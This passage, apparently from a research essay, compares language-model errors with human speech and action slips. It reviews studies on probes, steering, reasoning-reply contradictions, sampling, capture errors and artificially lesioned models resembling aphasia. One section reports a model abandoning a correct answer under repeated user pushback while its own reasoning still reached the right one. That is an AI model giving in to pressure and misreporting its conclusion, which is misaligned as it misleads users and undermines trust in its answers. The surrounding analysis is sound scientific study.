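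A later test on the same items also suggests that the threshold matters. Ding and Zhang asked directly whether one thing causes the other, and the right answer was always Yes. Qwen2.5-7B said Yes 17.5 percent of the time, down from 70 percent. When they refitted the threshold, a cutoff of about −6 perfectly separated the Yes and No cases in their calibration data. They dismissed the resulting increase in Yes answers as an artifact. It may have been one, but perfect separation at a shifted cutoff is also what a threshold offset would look like.

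There is better evidence of competence in another result. When the researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B to choose between two descriptions, one of which reversed cause and effect, it was always right. The correct option was always A, so a preference for A could have helped, but the same model chose A only 37.5 percent of the time when A read "Yes" and B read "No". The model can apparently use the story to answer a question about causes, but this doesn't show that it was trying to give the right answer when it got the Yes/No question wrong.

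### Dangerous symptoms that a model did not flag

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on a higher-stakes task, identifying hazards in 400 patient messages and case notes. Of these, 144 described a hazard such as an overdose or a dangerous drug interaction, and the model flagged 65 of them, or 45.1 percent. A probe on its hidden states distinguished hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 98.2 percent. Basu and colleagues subtract the first percentage from the second and report a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its actions.

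Subtracting the 45.1 percent from the AUC is not meaningful, because the two figures measure different things. The 45.1 percent is the share of hazards the model caught at the threshold it used, and it leaves out the harmless cases. The AUC depends only on how the probe ranks hazardous cases against harmless ones, not on a threshold. Even a model whose scores ranked every case perfectly could catch only 45 percent of hazards if its threshold for raising an alarm were too high.

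Accuracy allows a fairer comparison. The model classified 281 of the 400 cases (70 percent) correctly, while the probe got 96 percent right. Some of that 26-point gap comes from how the researchers scored the replies. The model answered in free text, and a program searched for phrases such as "call 911" or "contact your provider", so advice to "contact the patient's healthcare provider" counted as a miss. When scored with a broader list of phrases, the model caught 72.9 percent of the hazards.

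The probe may also have had an easy task. A single physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients. A rule that flagged everything written by that physician would be right 80 percent of the time without any medical knowledge. The probe did better than that, but it already had an AUC of 96.4 percent at the first layer, before most of the model's processing. Much of what it detected was probably the messages' vocabulary and style, like the surface features that predicted correct free-text answers in Villuri and colleagues' study.

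Basu and colleagues then tried to use the information to improve the answers of two models, Steerling-8B and Qwen. Steerling-8B routes its calculation through 33,732 labeled concepts, and they changed the values of the concepts most associated with each hazard. In Qwen, they amplified hazard-related features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a hidden state into many separate features. They also shifted Qwen's hidden state from the average for missed hazards toward the average for detected ones.

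| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts in Steerling | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts in Steerling | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Hazard features in Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Push toward detected hazards, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Push in a random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Push toward detected hazards, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

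Only strong pushes did more good than harm, and even the best one left 76 percent of the missed hazards uncorrected. The researchers had no random push of strength 10 for comparison, but a random push of strength 5 did more harm than good.

Basu and colleagues conclude that the model has the knowledge but current methods can't make it use it. The results fit equally well with a model that never used the probe's information to judge danger. This is partly because the pushes followed the direction from missed to detected hazards, which was about 60 degrees away from the probe's direction, from harmless to hazardous cases.

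### Do a model's own states contain anything special?

If a probe detects something specific to the model, such as an answer it is preparing to give, the model's own hidden states should be more informative than another model's. If the probe detects only information about the question, another model's states should be just as informative.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for a related signal in *Masked by Consensus*. They trained probes on the hidden state at the end of a question to predict whether a model would answer correctly. Some probes used that model's own hidden states, and others used those of a different model reading the same question. The main experiments tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on three sets of factual questions and two of math problems.

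On the full sets, a model's own states usually gave no advantage. One reason is that models tend to get the same questions wrong. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of the factual questions, so whatever predicted Gemma's success also predicted Llama's fairly well. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at the questions one model got right and the other got wrong.

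On those factual questions, a model's own states predicted its success slightly better than another model's states did. When the researchers added a larger model to the comparison, the advantage for the three smaller models was 0.015 to 0.034 in AUC. This advantage grew in the deeper layers, which would be consistent with a signal about whether the model had retrieved a fact. On math problems, a model's own states had no advantage, and another model's states were sometimes better.

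These probes predicted whether an answer would be right, not what it was, so they did not directly test for an intended answer. Their results still make it risky to describe a successful probe as reading what a model privately knows, since most of the signal was available from any model that had processed the question. The same comparison would be useful for the smoking example. If Mistral's hidden states predicted the right answers as well as Qwen's own, the probe's Yes would reflect the question rather than anything specific to Qwen.

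A model's hidden state for the same fact also varies with how the question is asked. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, compared the states of 16 models across different wordings, formats and languages. They kept only questions that a model had answered correctly in their original form. Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly under new conditions 83.8 percent of the time for facts with more stable states, compared with 66.3 percent for facts with less stable ones. Even a right answer may therefore depend on the wording, and a probe's success with one wording is weak evidence that the model has a settled answer.

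### Four candidates for the target

A decodable answer is the weakest candidate for a target, and there are at least three others:

| Candidate | How researchers can find it | Why it may not be a target |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable answer | A probe recovers it from a hidden state | The model may not use it |
| Causally active answer | Changing it changes the output | It may never have been ahead of the alternatives |
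| Planned output | The model gives it when made to answer early | The model may change course for a good reason |
| Written answer | The model's reasoning states it | The final reply may be a fresh attempt |

Causal activity is better evidence than decodability that a model was trying to give the decoded answer, and Park and colleagues' edits to multiple-choice answers demonstrate it better than the experiments on causal questions or patient messages. But an answer can be causally active without being the one the model was trying to give. Evidence for Yes may make a model less confident in No without ever having put it on course to answer Yes, just as votes for a losing candidate reduce the winner's margin even if the loser was never close to winning.

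### Answers that a model settles on early

When a model reasons in writing before it replies, researchers can find out what it would have answered earlier by cutting off the reasoning and making it answer at once. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) summarizes several such experiments, in which the early answer often matched the final one, especially in larger models and on easy problems.

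*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined 168,302 steps where the written reasoning did not match a measure of which answer the model had settled on. In the most common problem, 58 percent of the cases its detectors flagged, the model had already settled on an answer and kept writing steps that barely affected it. Replacing the text of these steps left accuracy essentially unchanged, while replacing neighboring steps lowered it more. So a model can be committed to an answer well before it states one, which is roughly what having an intended answer requires.

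A slip would be a case in which the model was committed to the right answer but gave another. *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) describes something close to this on competition math problems. The researchers cut a model's reasoning at many intermediate points, let the model continue from each, and collected the answers. In some cases, most of the continuations reached the right answer even though the original run had ended with a wrong one. They saw no cases in which the original run ended with the right answer but most of the continuations reached a wrong one.

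This resembles Dell's model of speech, in which the speaker usually produces the right word. But the continuations are separate runs, so they show what the model tends to do from a given point, not what it was about to do on the run that failed. Boomer and Laver's definition of a slip requires a current intention, so someone who usually takes the train but decides to drive has not made a slip. A model that abandons its early answer may also have done so for a reason, good or bad.

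### Right in the reasoning, wrong in the reply

The answer a model was trying to give is most explicit when the model has written it down. *Landscape of Thoughts* (2025) gives an example from a multiple-choice question about percentages. The model's reasoning ends with a calculation that comes to 28 percent, which is option B, but the model then writes, "The answer is C," which is 36 percent.

The right answer can be found here without a probe, and there is little doubt that the model's own calculation produced it. But if the model matched 28 percent to the wrong letter, the error may be more like misreading a ballot than making a slip of the tongue.

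Such contradictions are hard to count. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (Santano, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to check safety tests of three models for replies that did not follow from the model's reasoning. The rates of inconsistency ranged from 0 to 26 percent, depending on the model and the test. But these rates include six kinds of inconsistency, such as reasoning too thin to support any answer, and only one kind is a reply that reverses the reasoning's conclusion. The highest rate was for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose developer releases only summaries of its reasoning, so some inconsistencies may come from the summaries.

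Readers sometimes misidentify the conclusion of a piece of reasoning. In a pilot for *VIDEOP2R* (2025), human annotators who read 400 responses agreed on the answer 95 percent of the time, and disagreed mostly where the reasoning was unclear. If reasoning and reply seem to contradict each other in only a few percent of cases, most of those cases could be misreadings. Models also often state no conclusion before the reply. In *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026), which tested models on images with text, only 34 percent of the reasoning passages stated an answer.

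That study also found that when a reply overturned a wrong answer in the reasoning, the model had typically started the task again and answered from the image. A reply can therefore be a second attempt rather than a report of the first. A second attempt could presumably also replace a right answer with a wrong one, and then the model would have changed its answer without slipping. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found right replies after corrupted reasoning even when the researchers had removed the question, so a reply can also differ from the reasoning without the model starting again.

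### When a user pushes back

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, looked at what happens when a user challenges a right answer. They asked Qwen3-32B a question and then pushed back eight times, expressing doubt, appealing to experts or suggesting a wrong answer, but never offering new evidence. One question was where tonsil tissue is commonly found. After the user asked "Are you sure?", the model went through the options again in its reasoning and concluded that the answer was C, but its reply gave D.

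With reasoning switched on, the model eventually changed a right answer to a wrong one on 12 percent of general-knowledge questions. In 50.7 percent of these cases, its reasoning still reached the right answer when the reply first went wrong, compared with 50.0 percent on a harder set of questions. A second language model, GPT-4o, checked 100 cases of right reasoning followed by a wrong reply. It agreed that the reasoning reached the right answer in 86 of them and found no clear conclusion in 13.

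The researchers also measured the probabilities of the answer letters at the point between the reasoning and the answer. The right letter was the most probable in 84 percent of these cases, and its average probability across all of them was 0.82. Li and colleagues infer that something later in the process overrides it. If the program drew its tokens at random, chance may explain some of the errors, because a letter with a probability of 0.82 is not drawn 18 percent of the time, and the researchers had selected cases in which the right letter was not drawn. But chance alone would not explain why the errors were concentrated in the rounds where the user had suggested a specific wrong letter.

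To repair these errors, Li and colleagues had the model rewrite its replies to match its reasoning. On the general-knowledge questions, this corrected 13 percent of the replies it changed and turned 56 percent from right to wrong. By then the reasoning often mentioned both the right option and the user's, and the new reply could use either. The reasoning therefore pointed to a single answer less clearly than the extracted letters suggest, and Li and colleagues prefer to describe a partial decoupling rather than a model that "knows and lies".

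These cases are poor examples of slips because the user pressured the model. A person who privately concludes that the answer is C but says D to end an argument is giving in, and he means to say D. The tonsil case is less clear, because the user had not proposed any answer.

### When nobody pushes back

Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026), in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, found the same contradiction without putting any pressure on the models. They defined logical operators, some with invented names, and asked models to work out chains of them. ZENT, for example, is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A seven-step chain combines the first two values, then combines the result with the third, and so on.

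Claude Sonnet 4 got 31 of 450 seven-step problems wrong. In all 31, it carried out every step correctly, arrived at "True", and then answered "False". When the researchers showed the model its own working in a new conversation and asked what the last step had produced, it gave the right value all 31 times.

The errors have some features of a slip. They were occasional, affecting roughly one in eight of the problems whose answer was True. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 hardly changed how often they occurred, so random sampling was not the cause. Yet when the researchers reran the 31 failed problems at temperature 0, only 46 percent failed the same way. Small numerical differences between runs must have changed the outcome, which suggests that the choice between "True" and "False" was close.

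Other features of the errors are less like a slip. In every error, the model answered "False" when the right answer was "True", and Rao and colleagues suspect that it defaults to "False" when it becomes uncertain over a long chain. Oddly, the errors also largely disappeared at eight steps. At seven steps, a prompt that made the model look up and write out each result in a fixed format produced no errors in 300 problems, compared with 34 under the ordinary prompt.

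Still, when a model ends its working with "True" and then answers "False", that is the best candidate for a case where it had an intended answer and lost it. The result of the last step is the answer to the problem, so once the model has written "True" there, it has nothing left to work out. The main doubt is whether the model based its final "False" on that written result or on a separate guess from the question. Researchers could test this by changing the last line of the working from "True" to "False", or the reverse, and checking how often the final answer changes to match.

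## Which model errors follow the pattern of human slips

Rao and colleagues reran the 31 problems on which Claude had worked out "True" but answered "False", and fewer than half failed the same way. People also slip only some of the time. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) describes a speaker who meant to say "I am a sheep in wolf's clothing" but said "lamb's clothing", 40 minutes after getting the phrase right. In *A diary study of action slips in healthy individuals*, 189 volunteers recorded their slips for a week and noted an average of 6.4 each, among the thousands of things a person does.

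A model's error can also resemble a human slip when the wrong answer is more familiar than the right one, or when the two are similar in both sound and meaning, as "rat" and "cat" are.

### Sporadic and systematic errors

The linguist Pit Corder argued in 1967 that language teachers should separate two kinds of failure in their learners. He called unsystematic failures "mistakes" and kept the word "errors" for systematic ones, which reflect the rules the learner is following at the time. A learner who writes "she go" once on a page of correct verbs has made a mistake, while one who writes it every time has probably not learned the rule.

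Corder's mistakes include slips, but his distinction between mistakes and errors is hard to apply to a page of writing, because the learner may use a given construction only once or twice. The problem is smaller with a language model, since researchers can ask it the same question as often as they like.

Some models' answers vary because the program draws each token at random. Suppose only two tokens have any real chance, and the logit of the right one exceeds that of the wrong one by m. At temperature T, the chance of drawing the right token is

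p = 1 / (1 + exp(−m/T))

| Lead of the right token (m) | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 90.0% | 98.8% | 100% |
| −0.2 | 45.0% | 40.1% | 0% |
| −4 | 1.8% | 0.03% | 0% |

When the right answer's logit is 2.2 higher than the wrong one's, the model gets the answer wrong one time in ten at temperature 1, and a second attempt will usually be right. Lowering the temperature makes the error rarer, and greedy decoding removes it.

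A large threshold offset that shifts every margin towards YES can produce a lead of −4 when the right answer is NO. Asking again then hardly helps, and lowering the temperature makes the error more likely. Under greedy decoding the model fails every time, as Qwen3-0.6B did on all 600 invalid conclusions in the logic test.

The middle row shows that judging a model's errors from one decoding setting can mislead. At temperature 1, the model is right nearly half the time, so its errors look sporadic. Under greedy decoding, it is always wrong, even though the right and wrong tokens are almost equally probable. A model that repeats an error under greedy decoding may therefore have assigned the right answer almost as much probability as the wrong one.

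Greedy decoding also makes the comparison with people awkward. It gives the same output for the same text, apart from small numerical differences between runs, whereas no person is in exactly the same state twice. A slightly reworded question is a fairer equivalent of a speaker's next attempt. Qwen3-0.6B kept answering YES when the researchers swapped the order of the options, so its errors are systematic on this test too.

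Sampling errors resemble slips in their timing. They also have a similar cause to the errors in Dell's model of speech, where random noise can make a competing word more active than the intended one. But Dell's noise acts while the words are still competing, whereas a language model's token is drawn at random after the model has finished scoring the options. A token with a probability of 10 percent is supposed to be drawn one time in ten. The most probable token also shouldn't always be treated as the target. If a model asked to name a fruit gives "apple" a probability of 60 percent and "pear" 30 percent, "pear" is not an error when the program draws it.

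### Thirty answers to the same question

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, sorted the errors of four models with seven or eight billion parameters. They asked each model trivia questions, sampled 30 answers to each question at temperature 1, and counted how often the right answer and the most common wrong one appeared. The last column of the table below adds the human case that each pattern most resembles.

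| Pattern | What happens in 30 attempts | Closest human case |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer at least half the time | Saying "I don't know" |
| Consistently correct | The right answer appears at least half the time, with or without occasional errors | Knowing the answer, and sometimes slipping |
| Consistently incorrect | The same wrong answer appears at least half the time | A false belief |
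| Two competing answers | A right and a wrong answer each appear at least 5 times, at rates no more than 5 apart | Hesitating between two answers |
| Many answers | More than 10 different answers appear | Guessing |

These patterns covered 96 percent of the errors that one of the models, Mistral-7B-Instruct, made on the trivia questions.

Occasional errors on questions that a model usually gets right most resemble human slips, but random sampling of answers would produce them on its own. A model with a 90 percent chance of answering correctly on each attempt will get all 30 attempts right only 4 percent of the time, so we should expect at least one error on most such questions.

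Orgad and colleagues split the consistently incorrect cases by whether the right answer ever appeared. When it did, they thought the model seemed to have some knowledge of it. This is weak evidence by itself, because an answer with a 5 percent probability has a 79 percent chance of appearing at least once in 30 attempts. Someone making 30 random guesses among 20 plausible names would have the same chance of giving the right one at least once.

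They got better evidence from a probe trained to predict whether an answer was correct, using the hidden state at the tokens that give the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia, the probe's AUC was 0.85, against 0.75 for the best of the main measures based on the model's output. They then used the probe to choose one of the model's 30 answers to each question. This hardly improved accuracy on questions the model mostly got right, but raised it by 30 to 40 points in some of the groups where the model mostly gave one wrong answer, switched between two answers, or gave many different ones.

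A model can repeatedly give the same wrong answer even though a probe could identify the right one from its hidden states. By Corder's test these errors are systematic, but repeated errors may still be slips. A father who often calls his younger son by the elder one's name may have the right boy and the right name in mind every time. Each error is then a slip, because he meant to say the younger son's name.

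The probe does not supply such a name for the model. Like the probe that ranked "Volvo Buses" first, it read hidden states computed after an answer was in the text, so it tested recognition. It could choose the right answer only if the model had produced it at least once. It also did not detect falsehood in general. When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one task and tested it on another, it rarely did better than a measure based on the logits alone, unless the two tasks called on similar skills, such as recalling facts.

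Another of their probes tried to predict which pattern a model's answers to a question would follow. It did well on refusals and on questions that drew many different answers, with AUCs between 0.84 and 0.90, but reached only 0.59 to 0.67 on consistently incorrect answers. The hidden states indicated fairly clearly that a model would scatter its guesses, but only faintly that it would keep giving the same wrong answer.

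Orgad and colleagues suggest that, because models learn by predicting likely tokens, the mechanisms that favor likely text may override those that favor true answers. They did not test this, but if it is true, the consistent errors would be something like bad habits.

### Capture errors

Norman examined about 1,000 slips, mostly in action rather than speech. In one type, the capture error, a strong habit replaces a similar but less usual act. For example, a man counting pages at a copying machine counted "8, 9, 10, Jack, Queen, King" because he had been playing cards.

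Norman explains slips in terms of stored routines, which he calls schemas. An intention activates a high-level schema, such as driving home, which activates lower-level ones for steering, braking and following the route. Each runs when it is active enough and the situation matches its conditions well enough. A very active schema can run on a poorer match.

Suppose a driver wants to stop at the fish store, a short way off the road home. Most of the trip is the same as usual, so the driver needs only one extra schema, for turning off at the right place. If that schema is not active enough at the turn, the ordinary routine continues and the driver goes home without stopping at the store.

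The psychologist James Reason estimates in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* that such intrusions make up about 40 percent of absent-minded slips. They occur mostly in familiar places, during well-practiced tasks, when the person is distracted just when they need to make a choice. A change of plan or circumstances makes them more likely. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker on a route he normally drove with a single-decker. A low railway bridge sheared off the top deck, killing six people. He told the inquest that it had not been in his mind that he was driving a double-decker.

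The bus driver may not have had a contrary intention at all, since he had forgotten the fact that made the route dangerous. In *The Psychology of Slips*, Sellen and Norman (1992) quote a case in which the contrary intention was clearly present throughout. Someone who had planned to lock the door but leave the chain off locked it and then put the chain on out of habit, while thinking that this was not what they wanted to do.

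### Models that revert to common sense

Training rewards a language model for continuing text in the usual way, and this can conflict with an instruction much as the routine of driving home conflicts with the plan to turn for the fish store. Suppose someone asks a model to write out "Mary Had a Little Lamb" with "goat" in place of "lamb". Most of the words are the familiar ones, and each makes the familiar next word more probable. When the model reaches the word it should change, everything except the instruction favors "lamb".

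The smoking question has some of this structure, because the story favors Yes and ordinary text about smoking favors No.

Psychologists look for action slips by comparing trials on which habit and goal agree with trials on which they conflict. Wood reports nine such experiments in *A Novel Measure Of Habits And Goal-Directed Control*. With one exception, people did well when the two agreed and worse when they conflicted. On easy questions about nested sentences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better when the events were familiar, but the difference nearly vanished with extended thinking. This resembles the way people fall back on habit when they aren't paying attention.

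But a preference for the familiar answer does not distinguish a slip from a guess. Reason explains nearly all human error with one principle. When people lack the attention, memory or knowledge needed for the right response, they default to a frequent response that suits the context. So a person who says "Sydney" instead of "Canberra" may be guessing or slipping.

One of Reason's examples shows how close the two can be. He asks a series of questions whose answers are "oak", "croak", "joke", "cloak" and "smoke", and then asks what people call the white of an egg. Most say "yolk". They know that the yolk is the yellow part, but they may never have had "white" or "albumen" in mind. They may have said the first word that rhymed and had to do with eggs.

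Gemma's answer that BMW makes the Volvo B58 could be an error of this sort, since BMW has a well-known engine with that name. Norman describes a speaker who told someone to go to Lick Observatory to see the stars, then explained that he had been thinking of Palomar and even picturing it. The speaker had lived near Lick for years, and his association between "observatory" and "Lick" accounts for the wrong word, but only his report of picturing Palomar shows that he had a different one in mind. The association between "B58" and BMW could explain Gemma's answer in the same way, but there is no similar report to show that the model had encoded the right one.

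Ding and Zhang's results are not a clear example of habit either. If common sense points to the wrong answer on every question, a model that always followed it would score zero, but their models scored much closer to chance.

Researchers could separate these explanations by replacing smoking and lung cancer with invented words, which would leave no familiar answer available. A model that still failed just as often would have trouble with the question itself. If the failures came from habit, they should mostly disappear with the invented words, and among real examples they should be most common where the usual association is strongest in ordinary text.

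For an error to resemble a slip, the model should also give the instructed answer most of the time. A driver who misses the turn to the fish store every evening has probably not taken in that the store is there. Testing a model for slips therefore means finding questions on which it usually follows the story but occasionally doesn't, then comparing the two kinds of run.

Even that would not show whether the model would otherwise have given the instructed answer. To find out, researchers would have to identify the part of the calculation that promotes the familiar answer and weaken it. If the model then gave the instructed answer, and only when the story supported it, the familiar answer had been displacing it. If the model merely became less sure, there may have been no instructed answer to displace. The closest parallel to the door chain would be a model that wrote in its reasoning that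 the answer in this world is Yes and then replied No.

### Picture naming with a damaged model

In slips of the tongue, people also tend to replace a word with one of the same kind, such as a noun with another noun. Models' errors are similar in this respect. When Gemma failed to name Volvo, all its wrong answers were vehicle makers or their products. But anyone guessing would also name a company, so this is weak evidence of how the error arose.

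Errors in sound are more informative. A speaker who says "mat" for "cat" may have chosen the right word and gone wrong at the second step, finding its sounds. A language model has no such step, because it outputs pieces of spelling rather than sounds.

Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) tested for this difference in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* by comparing a model with people who have aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. If the model lacks the second step, it should match people on errors that come from choosing the wrong word, but not on errors that come from assembling the wrong sounds. Healthy speakers name pictures almost perfectly, while people with aphasia make enough errors of each type to count.

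The human data came from 88 people who had had a stroke at least six months earlier. They named the 175 pictures in a standard clinical test, and most of the people took the test many times, which gave 165,375 scored responses.

The model was LLaVA 1.6, which takes an image and a question and answers in text. It rarely fails in enough different ways to compare with a patient, so the researchers damaged it. They picked one of its 40 layers and a share of the units in that layer, from 10 to 100 percent, and multiplied each weight w belonging to those units by a random factor:

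w′ = w · (1 + ε), where ε follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

They used values of σ from 1.1 to 2.0. This is heavy damage, since 18 to 31 percent of the affected weights change sign. They repeated every combination with 50 sets of random numbers, which produced about 37 million attempts to name a picture.

A trained classifier sorted the model's responses into the eight categories of the clinical test. For each category, the researchers ranked the 175 pictures by how often people gave that type of response, and again by how often the damaged model did. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's ρ, which is 1 if the order is identical and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The examples "moth", "buttercup", "dragonfly" and "flitterfly" come from an earlier study, *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (Yang, Guan and colleagues,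 2026). The other wrong words are invented.

| Response | Example for a picture of a butterfly | Predicted to match? | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | butterfly | Yes | 0.50 |
| Semantic error | moth | Yes | 0.32 |
| Mixed error, related in meaning and sound | dragonfly | Yes | 0.41 |
| Unrelated word | hammer | Yes | 0.44 |
| Nonword that sounds like the target | flitterfly | Left open | 0.35 |
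| No response | "I don't know" | Left open | 0.42 |
| Formal error, a real word related only in sound | buttercup | No | 0.11 |
| Neologism, a nonword unlike the target | tannick | No | 0.08 |

Six categories matched the human pattern to a statistically significant degree, and two did not. The four firm predictions of a match and the two of no match all held. Formal errors were more than twice as common as semantic ones, so rarity does not explain the result for formal errors.

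The correlations measure whether people and the model make errors on the same pictures, not whether they say the same wrong words. A ρ of 0.32 for semantic errors means that when patients tend to give a related word for a picture, the model is somewhat more likely than chance to do so too.

### Why the missing sounds matter, and where the argument strains

Patients are most likely to make a formal error when the target word has close neighbors in sound, as "cat" has "mat", "hat" and "cap". Whether a word has such neighbors has little to do with its meaning. A system that chooses words by meaning and never handles their sounds should therefore make any formal errors on different pictures than patients do. LLaVA's formal errors did occur on different pictures.

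English spelling reflects pronunciation fairly well, so a model trained on text might indirectly learn something about sound. Yang and colleagues accept this but argue that overlapping letters are not enough, because assembling speech involves individual sounds, syllables and stress. They predict that adding a component trained on speech sounds would make the formal errors match the human pattern as well.

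The nonwords fit this explanation less well. "Flitterfly" sounds like "butterfly", and in Dell's model nonwords come from the same step as formal errors. If the missing step explains why formal errors fail to match, nonwords should also fail to match, but their ρ was 0.35.

LLaVA can produce nonwords because it builds longer words from pieces, and a damaged model may join pieces that don't belong together. This explains how a model that doesn't use sounds can produce nonwords, but not why it produces them for the same pictures as patients do. Yang and colleagues propose that some pictures are harder for both patients and the model. A patient has trouble with the sounds of a long, uncommon word such as "stethoscope", while the model has trouble choosing the word, so both produce nonwords.

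This explanation is plausible, but it weakens the rest of the argument. If shared difficulty can produce a match for nonwords without any shared mechanism, it can do the same for semantic errors, unrelated words and failures to respond. All of these become more common when a picture is hard, and the two rankings of overall difficulty already agree fairly well (0.50). A stricter test would compare, for each picture, the share of errors that are semantic in people and in the model.

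One of the study's own results suggests that the model's errors might not follow the human pattern. Leaving aside failures to respond, the patients' most common type of error on a picture was never the model's most common type. On hard pictures, patients tended to produce formal errors and nonwords, while the model tended to give no usable response or produce neologisms.

The split between the six categories that match and the two that don't is also less sharp than it sounds. The 95 percent confidence interval for formal errors reaches up to 0.26, and the one for semantic errors starts at 0.17, so the two overlap. Finding a significant match for semantic errors but not for formal errors doesn't establish that the two differ. None of the 50 sets of random numbers gave a significant match for formal errors, which rules out chance in the noise as the explanation. All 50 used the same pictures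 and patients, though, so the result could still be due to the particular pictures used.

The prediction about formal errors had some basis in earlier work. In their earlier study of 278 people with aphasia, Yang and colleagues searched 4,000 ways of damaging the model for ones that reproduced each person's mix of responses. They matched all seven of that study's response categories for 79.5 percent of the people, and at least six for 97.8 percent. However, the damaged model made far fewer formal errors than patients do. The later study gave a reason for this and extended it to individual pictures.

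Yang and colleagues measured how evenly the model spread its probability over all tokens, from 0 when one token was certain to 1 when all were equally likely. Correct answers averaged 0.27, semantic and mixed errors both 0.39, formal errors 0.65 and neologisms 0.83. A mixed error like "dragonfly" therefore occurred under almost the same conditions as a semantic error like "moth", with probability split among a few related words. LLaVA has no feedback from sounds to words, so some mixed errors can arise as semantic errors that happen to sound like the target. Such coincidences do not explain why people make more mixed errors than chance predicts.

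### Damaged models that do not resemble patients

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, asked models for longer stretches of text and found much less resemblance. They set some of the weights in one part of one layer to zero in five models with about one billion parameters each. They gave the damaged models short tasks, such as describing a scene or repeating a sentence, and collected 112,426 responses. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked each response for symptoms from a list based on clinical tests. It also checked 6,000 texts from people, five-sixths of whom had aphasia.

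Every symptom on the list appeared somewhere in the models' output, but in very different proportions:

| Symptom | Human texts | Damaged models |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning unclear | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

A typical damaged model repeatedly generated the statement that the boy was pushing the girl. Roll and colleagues note that greedy decoding, which they used, can make such loops more common.

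In a subset of 561 texts that human experts had labeled, also, only 3 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in the models' texts, compared with 33 in people's. Fifty of the 306 human texts and none of the 255 model texts fitted the description of a classical type of aphasia.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) helps explain why studies of this kind disagree. It reports that experts looked at the output of earlier methods for giving models aphasia and saw mostly "model scrambles", such as loops and stray brackets, that no patient would produce. Its researchers therefore trained a classifier to tell scrambles from aphasic speech and used it to choose which attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention block) to switch off. Their method produced the intended type of aphasia in 38 of 42 settings. Six methods that relied instead on statistics of patients'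 speech did so in 2 to 10.

So these models can be damaged in ways that resemble aphasia, and a search for such damage will usually find it. This doesn't show that a model tends to break down as a person does. The same caution applies to Yang and colleagues' results, because they picked each patient's match from 4,000 kinds of damage.

The picture-naming results and Roll and colleagues' results are compatible because they answer different questions. Picture naming calls for a one-word answer, which gives a model little chance to loop or drift off topic. Yang and colleagues also asked mainly which pictures were hard, and a damaged model and a patient can fail on the same pictures in different ways.

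All these models failed because researchers had damaged them. Before the damage, LLaVA's ranking of the pictures by difficulty barely correlated with the patients' ranking (ρ = 0.13). Some of its errors came from misreading the image. It had trouble with a ball, an iron and a rake, which patients name easily. The match appeared only when noise disturbed the choice between words. It shows that related words are then among the most likely to come out, as they are in people.

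That finding concerns how words compete, and it gives no reason to think that an undamaged model slips. To look for slips, researchers would have to let an undamaged model name pictures at an ordinary sampling temperature, set aside the pictures it misreads, and compare the few remaining errors with those of healthy speakers.

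## How speakers and models notice and correct their own errors

A healthy speaker who calls a picture of a cat "dog" will often add "I mean, cat". The correction is strong evidence that "cat" was the target, because the speaker supplies the word without a hint from the listener. If a language model corrected a wrong answer without a hint, that would be better evidence of a target than a successful probe would be.

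### How often people correct themselves

People revise about one utterance in ten, according to *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring* (Gauvin and Hartsuiker, 2020). In Rudolf Meringer's collection of slips, speakers corrected 70 to 80 percent of their sound errors and 50 to 63 percent of their word errors. These rates may be too high, because collectors notice an error more easily when the speaker corrects it.

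In *Monitoring and self-repair in speech* (1983), Levelt analyzed 959 spontaneous corrections. Speakers usually stopped as soon as they detected a problem, though they tended to finish the word they were saying if it was correct. They then hesitated or used an expression such as "I mean" before trying again.

Speakers sometimes correct themselves without having made a slip. A speaker who says "a glass" and then "a tall glass" meant the first phrase but decided to be more precise. Pickering and Garrod (2014), in *Self-, other-, and joint monitoring using forward models*, describe experiments in which a picture sometimes changed while a participant was naming it. Some participants broke off the first name, although it was the right word when they started saying it. A correction therefore points to a slip only if the speaker returns to something they already meant to say.

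Many slips go uncorrected, either because the speaker doesn't notice or because the listener has obviously understood. Although a correction is evidence of a slip, a father who calls his younger son by his older son's name has made a slip whether or not he corrects it.

People can also notice an error without being able to correct it. Mandal, Fama and colleagues (2020), in *Brain Structures and Cognitive Abilities Important for the Self-Monitoring of Speech Errors*, studied 64 people with aphasia as they named pictures. Nobody had told them to point out their errors, but they noticed 40 percent on average. The researchers counted an error as noticed if the person rejected it ("no, not that") or tried again, even if the second attempt was also wrong.

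### Levelt's perceptual loop

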